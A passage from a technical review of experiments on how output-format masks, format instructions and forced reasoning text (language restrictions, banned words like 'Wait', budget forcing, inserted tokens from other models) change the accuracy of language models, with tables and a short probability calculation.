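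Ray's other results are harder to reconcile with the proof. Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. Every entry was valid JSON with or without the mask, but masking reduced the share with the right details from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 failures with masking, only the duration was wrong. In one case, the request was for a 30-minute meeting and the model wrote 180 minutes. In a separate test on the simple problems, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

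If every unmasked entry is already valid, a mask that removes only invalid text should have almost nothing to remove. The drop in the calendar task is much too large to be chance, so the two conditions must have differed in some other way. The mask may have been stricter than the program that checked the entries. For example, masking software often requires fields in one order, while a validator accepts any order. Ray's requests mention the duration first and the schema lists it fourth, so the mask may have forced an order that the model would not have used. Ray's data do not show whether this happened, but they do show that the software matters, because SmolLM2's accuracy under the same schema differed between two widely used programs for running models.

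In Verma's tests of tool calls, the effects of masking matched the proof. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B wrote valid calls every time without masking, and using it to enforce the schema did not change their accuracy, which stayed at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3 8B, masking raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100% and accuracy from 52.0% to 57.5%.

Small models also show no general loss of accuracy on tasks that need little reasoning. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as copying the details of a receipt into JSON. With masking, the score for correct content rose from 0.771 to 0.986 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama and stayed at 1.000 for the largest model. Some of the gain came from the mask making two models write prices as numbers, as the schema required, instead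 of as text ("4.98" in quotation marks).

The mask could not supply missing content. When a task required a web search and an email, the smallest model called only the search tool, even when masked, because the schema accepted a single call. Under one of the masks, the 1-billion-parameter Llama made both calls, and although the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", it got full marks.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

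If a required format reduces accuracy by interfering with reasoning, a model should do better when it reasons before the format applies. Lee and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, the model answered freely, and a second call put the answer into the required format. This was significantly more accurate than answering directly in the format in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly less accurate in two. The average gain was 6.8 points, which is larger than the loss from imposing the format.

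The surplus suggests that the second call did more than change the format. The model received the task again along with the first answer, so it could correct a mistake or pick an option if the first answer hadn't. On the science questions, five of the six open models scored higher after reformatting than with their free answers. A fairer comparison would also give the free answers a second pass. But the format clearly does not prevent a model from stating a right answer that it has already worked out.

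The second approach was to switch on the models' thinking mode, in which they write a reasoning trace before the visible reply. The prompt still asked for the format, and any mask applied only after the trace. On mathematics, the average loss compared with free answers fell from about 7 points to less than 1, but the other results were less consistent. Across all tasks, thinking improved 43 of the 72 comparisons and made 11 worse, and it did not restore the lost writing quality.

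The thinking results are better evidence about the cause than the two-step results, because the format instruction was present throughout. If the instruction reduced accuracy by distracting the model in some general way, the loss of accuracy should have remained. It mostly disappeared once the model could reason outside the required format.

The length of the replies supports this explanation. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of free and formatted answers to the same question. The formatted answer was shorter in 71% of them, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers most often became wrong when the format changed the reply's length the most, in either direction, with over 40% changing at the extremes. But each model answered each question only once per condition, with random sampling, so some answers would also have changed between two free replies. Hard questions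 may also lead to both unusual lengths and unstable answers, so this pattern alone does not prove that shorter reasoning caused the errors.

In their October experiments, Nguyen and colleagues compared having the model reason inside a field of the JSON object with having it reason in ordinary text and then write a short object containing just the answer. One task was to join the last letters of four names, so that "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca" gives "oyaa". They also distinguished a format mask, which enforced the JSON but let the answer be any string, from a validity mask, which also required exactly four letters.

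| Model | Reasoning inside JSON, both masks | Free reasoning, no mask | Free reasoning, format mask | Free reasoning, both masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.0% | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 9.8% | 54.2% | 55.0% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.6% | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.9% | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% |

After free reasoning, the format mask changed almost nothing, because these models already wrote the short object correctly. The validity mask improved every score because it added a fact about the answer. In the example with Camilo, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya", and requiring four letters restored the missing "a". In other cases, the mask only removed spaces between the letters, which a line of code could have done afterwards.

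For the two weaker models, where the reasoning was placed mattered far more than the format mask. Qwen3 1.7B wrote an average of 73 tokens inside JSON, compared with 157 when it reasoned freely first. The difference was smaller for Qwen3 8B, which wrote 109 tokens inside JSON and 138 when it reasoned freely first, and this model did slightly better inside JSON.

Ray tried the same idea on four small models. They got 26.8% of problems correct when a mask allowed only an answer, 36.5% when it also allowed a short explanation, and 40.7% when they solved the problem first and formatted the answer afterwards. The study is small, with 20 problems of each type per model, but we would expect this order if the models needed room to work out their answers.

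### How much of the loss comes from unlikely tokens?

In the open models that Lee and colleagues tested, masking accounted for 1.6 of the 5.5 lost points, or about 30%. The other 70% came from asking for a format in the prompt, which left the model free to write any token. On mathematics in JSON, masking's share was closer to 40%.

Unlikely tokens account for only part of that share, because a mask also prevents a model from breaking the format to continue its reasoning. GPT-5.4 nano's very short replies under the XML grammar illustrate this. Most of the total loss disappeared when models could think first, with the same prompts and masks, which suggests that lost room to reason is the main cause of both parts of the loss. No experiment has yet measured that share directly, for example by holding the length and content of the reasoning fixed while changing only the format.

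Masking probably does little harm here by forcing unlikely tokens, because the prompt makes the required tokens likely. If a model already gives 99% of its probability to valid tokens, masking the rest adds only 0.01 nats at that step. Lee and colleagues left out the condition with a mask but no format instruction in the prompt, because it produced incoherent output. The instruction therefore reduces accuracy itself, but it also prevents the greater harm of masking without it.

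Nguyen and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of unlikely tokens. They asked four Qwen models to classify film reviews with a single word, "Positive" or "Negative", and then masked both words, so the models had to contradict the prompt by choosing from ten substitutes, such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing". The masking didn't remove any written reasoning, because the answer was a single word either way.

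| Model | Only substitutes allowed | No mask | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 76.0% | 81.6% | 5.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 83.4% | 92.6% | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 80.8% | 89.6% | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 85.8% | 94.6% | 8.8 |

When a mask allowed only the two usual labels, accuracy stayed the same for three models and rose by 0.2 points for the fourth, so restricting the models to words they would have used anyway did not make them less accurate. With the substitute labels, the models still classified most reviews correctly, so much of the information behind the usual label also affected the probabilities of the other words. But those probabilities also reflect how common each substitute is and how well it fits the sentence. If a model gives "Negative" 99% of the probability, "Good" could still be more probable than "Unsatisfactory" for reasons unrelated to the film.

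## What happens to accuracy when the reasoning text itself is forced?

A required format seems to lower accuracy mostly by leaving a model less room to reason. Software can also let the model reason but control the reasoning text, by fixing its language, banning certain words, setting its length or inserting a passage. Some of these interventions make answers better, which suggests that unlikely text is not harmful in itself.

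### Reasoning only in Chinese

Some reasoning models from Chinese developers mix English into Chinese reasoning. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, link this mixing to reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, not keeping to one language. They gave MATH500, a set of 500 school and early university math problems, to QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model trained this way. It switched language in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese prompts, an average of 7.2 times per problem. An earlier model from the same family, without that training, switched in 8.8%.

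Only about 4% of the text in QwQ's answers was English, because most switches lasted a word or a phrase. For example, the model wrote "undefined", which is one token, while either Chinese equivalent takes two tokens and is more ambiguous. It also used English for technical terms and stock phrases such as "wait a minute". When it got stuck on a problem, it sometimes switched entirely to English, but often still failed to solve it.

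Li and colleagues then masked the English tokens, so the model could answer only in Chinese. Accuracy on MATH500 fell by 5.6 points, or 28 problems, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0017). The same mask raised accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of problems in the style of the Chinese university entrance exam. The researchers suggest that the model is better at these problems in Chinese, because its training text contained them mostly in that language, but that it still tends to switch to English.

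Decoding was greedy, so an English token was the model's top choice wherever it first switched to English. The mask therefore forced a less probable token on both sets of problems, yet accuracy fell on one set and rose on the other. The mask also blocked English phrases that start a check, such as "wait a minute", and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such a hard constraint may itself lower performance.

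A second experiment changed one token at a time. At points where the model switched language or came close to it, the researchers had the model complete its answer both with and without a switch, and recorded whether switching made a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. They trained a small probe to predict the switch's effect, mainly from the hidden state. During generation, software blocked the switches the probe classed as harmful and forced those it classed as helpful.

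Over five random splits of the problems, accuracy rose on average by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on Gaokao Cloze, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 2.1. On Gaokao Cloze, two thirds of the interventions pushed the model towards English, even though banning English completely had also raised accuracy there. The Gaokao Cloze gain is hard to attribute to the probe, because in a separate test on the same set, its correct and incorrect judgements of which language switches were helpful or harmful almost cancelled out.

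### Thinking in the user's language

A reasoning trace is of little use to someone who can't read it, so developers may want a model to reason in the user's language. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters in eleven languages. The questions came from AIME (an American mathematics competition), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MGSM (school mathematics).

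In one condition, the prompt simply told the model which language to think in. In the other, the researchers also started the trace with a sentence in that language, meaning "By request, I will start thinking in" it, and let the model continue. These are the averages for the two largest models:

| Model and questions | Trace in requested language, instruction only | Trace in requested language, with prefix | Accuracy, instruction only | Accuracy, with prefix |
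|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1 32B, AIME | 46.3% | 97.9% | 25.5% | 17.0% |
| Distilled R1 32B, GPQA | 42.3% | 96.6% | 40.3% | 33.4% |
| Distilled R1 32B, MGSM | 94.0% | 98.8% | 70.2% | 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, AIME | 32.9% | 95.8% | 44.8% | 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, GPQA | 32.8% | 94.7% | 53.6% | 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B, MGSM | 83.1% | 98.6% | 75.4% | 71.9% |

When the models were only instructed to reason in a particular language, they often used another. On AIME problems, Distilled R1 32B reasoned in English nearly every time it was instructed to use French. When instructed to use Japanese, it mostly reasoned in Chinese, even if the problem was in Japanese. So the accuracy figures without a prefix mostly measure reasoning in English and Chinese. If the prefix reduced AIME accuracy only on traces whose language it changed, accuracy on those traces fell by about 16 points for Distilled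 R1 and 24 for Skywork.

On MGSM, Distilled R1 32B already used the requested language in 94% of cases. Adding the same kind of prefix changed little, and accuracy rose slightly. So the prefix does not in itself lower accuracy, at least on easy problems.

Forced-language scores can also understate the loss in accuracy. *ExpLang* (2026) points out that some models continue to reason partly in English after a prefix in another language, which inflates their scores. It proposes two corrections, one that leaves out such answers and one that counts them as wrong. The first can still overstate the accuracy of a model that reverts to English mainly on hard questions, because it leaves those questions out.

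The loss is not always large. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) used much shorter prefixes, such as "D'accord," for French and "Sawa," for Swahili, on a model trained with a new form of reinforcement learning. The reasoning always matched the language of the question in all ten languages other than Swahili, and the paper calls the loss of performance minor. But it measured this on MGSM, where Qi and colleagues also found the smallest effects. Rewarding the model during training for keeping to the user's language also lowered accuracy, especially in languages with little training text.

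*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found that forcing models to reason in the language of the input made them less accurate on reasoning-heavy tasks but more accurate on culturally grounded ones. Like the Gaokao result, the gain would make sense if the relevant training text was mostly in that language.

### Unfamiliar text or a weaker language?

The prefix fixed only the first sentence of the trace, and the model wrote the rest from its own probabilities. Accuracy can therefore fall even when no mask forces unlikely tokens throughout the text. A simpler explanation is that models reason less well in languages that appear less often in their training data. Consistent with this, Qi and colleagues found that models were more accurate when they thought in English than in other languages, even when the question was in another language and a prefix made them think in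 English.

Training can make the imposed language more likely, which helps to separate the two explanations. Qi and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Distilled R1 on 100 worked solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then used the requested language in nearly all traces for Thai and Telugu and in about 80% for Japanese. Its accuracy was still lower than the original model's, and training on 250 examples recovered only a little of the loss. Reasoning in Telugu was no longer unusual for this model, so the remaining loss is hard to attribute to improbability. But training on machine-translated solutions may itself have reduced accuracy.

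Another test changed the language of the reasoning but kept its content. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) took traces written in Swahili or Telugu and inserted them into prompts in other languages, either unchanged or translated into English. Models usually answered more accurately with the English version, so part of the loss comes from reading and using the reasoning rather than writing it. But translation can also clarify confused text, and English is probably more predictable to these models, so the comparison changes the text's probability as well as its language.

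### Banning "Wait" and adding it

Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they check a step or change direction. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) describes a method that suppresses words like this, including "Hmm" and "Alternatively", by lowering their logits throughout the trace. In five model families, the method shortened traces by 27% to 51%, with little loss of accuracy overall.

The ban forces a less probable word wherever "Wait" would have been the model's first choice. The small loss of accuracy suggests that many of the checks were unnecessary. It doesn't show that models can do without self-correction, because a model that cannot write "Wait" can still write "Let me verify this". The bans in the Taboo experiment had the same weakness.

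Budget forcing controls the length of the trace. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *s1*, using a 32-billion-parameter model they had trained on 1,000 worked solutions. To shorten a trace, software inserts the marker that ends the thinking, and the model has to answer. To lengthen one, the software replaces that marker with "Wait" when the model is about to write it. Lengthening raised accuracy on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two correct answers.

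*It's Not That Simple* (Guojun Wu, 2025) examined the method and found that most of the relation between length and accuracy came from cutting traces short. Adding "Wait" gave inconsistent results because the model could go back and forth between answers. Stopping a model early removes reasoning it may need, even though the marker inserted to stop it is an ordinary token. Adding "Wait" where the model would otherwise stop inserts an unlikely token but keeps all the earlier reasoning.

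### Eight tokens from a weaker model

Inserted text can also introduce an approach that the model would rarely have tried. In *It Takes 8 Tokens* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 wrote the first 50 tokens of a solution, Gemma 3 4B wrote the next few, and Qwen finished it. Gemma is much weaker than Qwen at mathematics. With greedy decoding, Gemma solved 40.7% of 1,763 test problems and Qwen solved 58.3%.

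The researchers tested the method on hard problems that Qwen had failed to solve in four attempts. They measured how often at least one of eight new attempts was right:

| Inserted text | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 18.1% |
| 8 tokens from Gemma | 23.2% |
| 16 tokens from Gemma | 26.6% |
| 32 tokens from Gemma | 24.3% |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 177 problems, which would make the gains 9, 15 and 11 problems. The smallest gain could easily be chance, and the table shows the insertion point with the strongest gains. The choice of problems also favours the insertion, because Qwen's own sampling had failed on them. A different way of generating solutions could do better there without being better overall. The result is good evidence that the two methods solve partly different problems, but it doesn't show that inserted text raises accuracy in general.

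One of the paper's examples shows how little a model's own sampling can vary. The problem is to find the ratio between the perimeters of a rectangle and a rhombus. After its first 50 tokens, Qwen continued with "of the perimeter of the rectangle to the", which it gave a probability of 99.9%. Sampling again from that point would almost always give the same eight tokens. The text after them could still vary, but in this case it led to a wrong answer.

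Wang and colleagues then used the insertions to train Qwen, making it more likely to write the short passages that had led to right answers, whichever model wrote them. With insertions from Gemma, Qwen's greedy accuracy on the 1,763 problems rose from 58.3% to 64.2%. It reached only 61.9% when Qwen wrote all the candidate passages itself. A second run with Gemma reached 63.9%, and a run with a Mistral model reached 63.4%, so the advantage does not depend on a single run or on Gemma. After training, Qwen needed no inserted text when it answered.

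### Half a solution from an earlier version

Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of solutions a model writes. In *Thinking Seeds*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested whether text from a version of the model saved earlier in training could restore some of that variety. The earlier version wrote the first half of each solution, and the final version completed it. For comparison, the final version also wrote whole solutions.

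Neither method had a consistent advantage with fewer than eight attempts per problem. With eight or more, the shared solutions were more likely to include a right answer on the harder problem sets. The inserted half therefore seems to have made the attempts more varied but not individually more reliable, so a user who asks a question once would see no clear benefit.

Yang and colleagues also used partial solutions from recent versions of the model as starting points in training. On a programming benchmark, the trained model scored 52.2% when it learned only from its own continuations, 50.2% when it also learned from the partial solutions, and 48.6% with ordinary training. They ran each configuration once, so the 2-point gap between the first two scores may not be reliable.

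In a mathematics run trained from such starting points, the model's next-token probabilities were most spread out near the point where it took over from the inserted text. Inserted text can therefore make a model less certain how to continue, even when a recent version of the same model wrote that text. This uncertainty helps the model explore several solutions but could be a disadvantage when it gives only one answer.

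### Does improbability predict the loss?

A short calculation shows what the probability of a passage can and cannot reveal. Suppose a model has reached some point in a problem and would write a certain passage next with probability p. Let A₁ be its chance of a right answer after that passage and A₀ its chance after anything else. Its ordinary accuracy from that point is

A = p·A₁ + (1 − p)·A₀

Forcing the passage gives an accuracy of A₁, so the change is

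A₁ − A = (1 − p)·(A₁ − A₀)

A₁ and A₀ both lie between 0 and 1, so forcing the passage can change accuracy by at most 1 − p in either direction. The limit is about 0.1 percentage points for the passage about the rectangle, which had a probability of 99.9%, and 99 points for a passage with a probability of 1%. Forcing an improbable passage can therefore have a large effect, but we can't tell from the formula whether accuracy will rise or fall.

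The limit is of little use for long passages because nearly every long passage is improbable as a whole. Probability per token avoids that problem but does not separate useful text from harmful text. A new idea for a proof and a random noun can be equally unlikely. In Cetoli's experiment, replacing "the" with unrelated words spoiled most answers, while the passages from Gemma continued the same solution sensibly.

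None of these experiments isolates the effect of making the text improbable. The models also reason less well in the languages they were forced to use, and the Chinese-only mask removed familiar technical terms and phrases the models use to start checking their work. Stopping a trace early removes some of the reasoning. The inserted passages from Gemma changed the content of the solution as well as its probability.

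In a cleaner test, researchers would write the same step of a solution in several ways, keeping the language, length and meaning the same but varying the probability under the model. They would insert each version at the same point, have the model finish the solution many times and compare accuracy. If the less probable versions led to lower accuracy, improbability itself would be a plausible cause.

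Li and colleagues have already made some of the necessary measurements. They compared answers with and without a forced language switch at a single token, and gave their probe a measure of how uncertain the model was about the language at that point. They used the results to predict which switches help, but did not relate the probability of the forced token to accuracy.

Wang and colleagues calculated the probability of each inserted passage under Qwen and gave improbable passages less weight in training. The trained model's accuracy was 64.2% with this weighting and 62.6% without it. This is weak evidence that improbable passages make worse training material, and it doesn't show that answers generated after such passages are less accurate.
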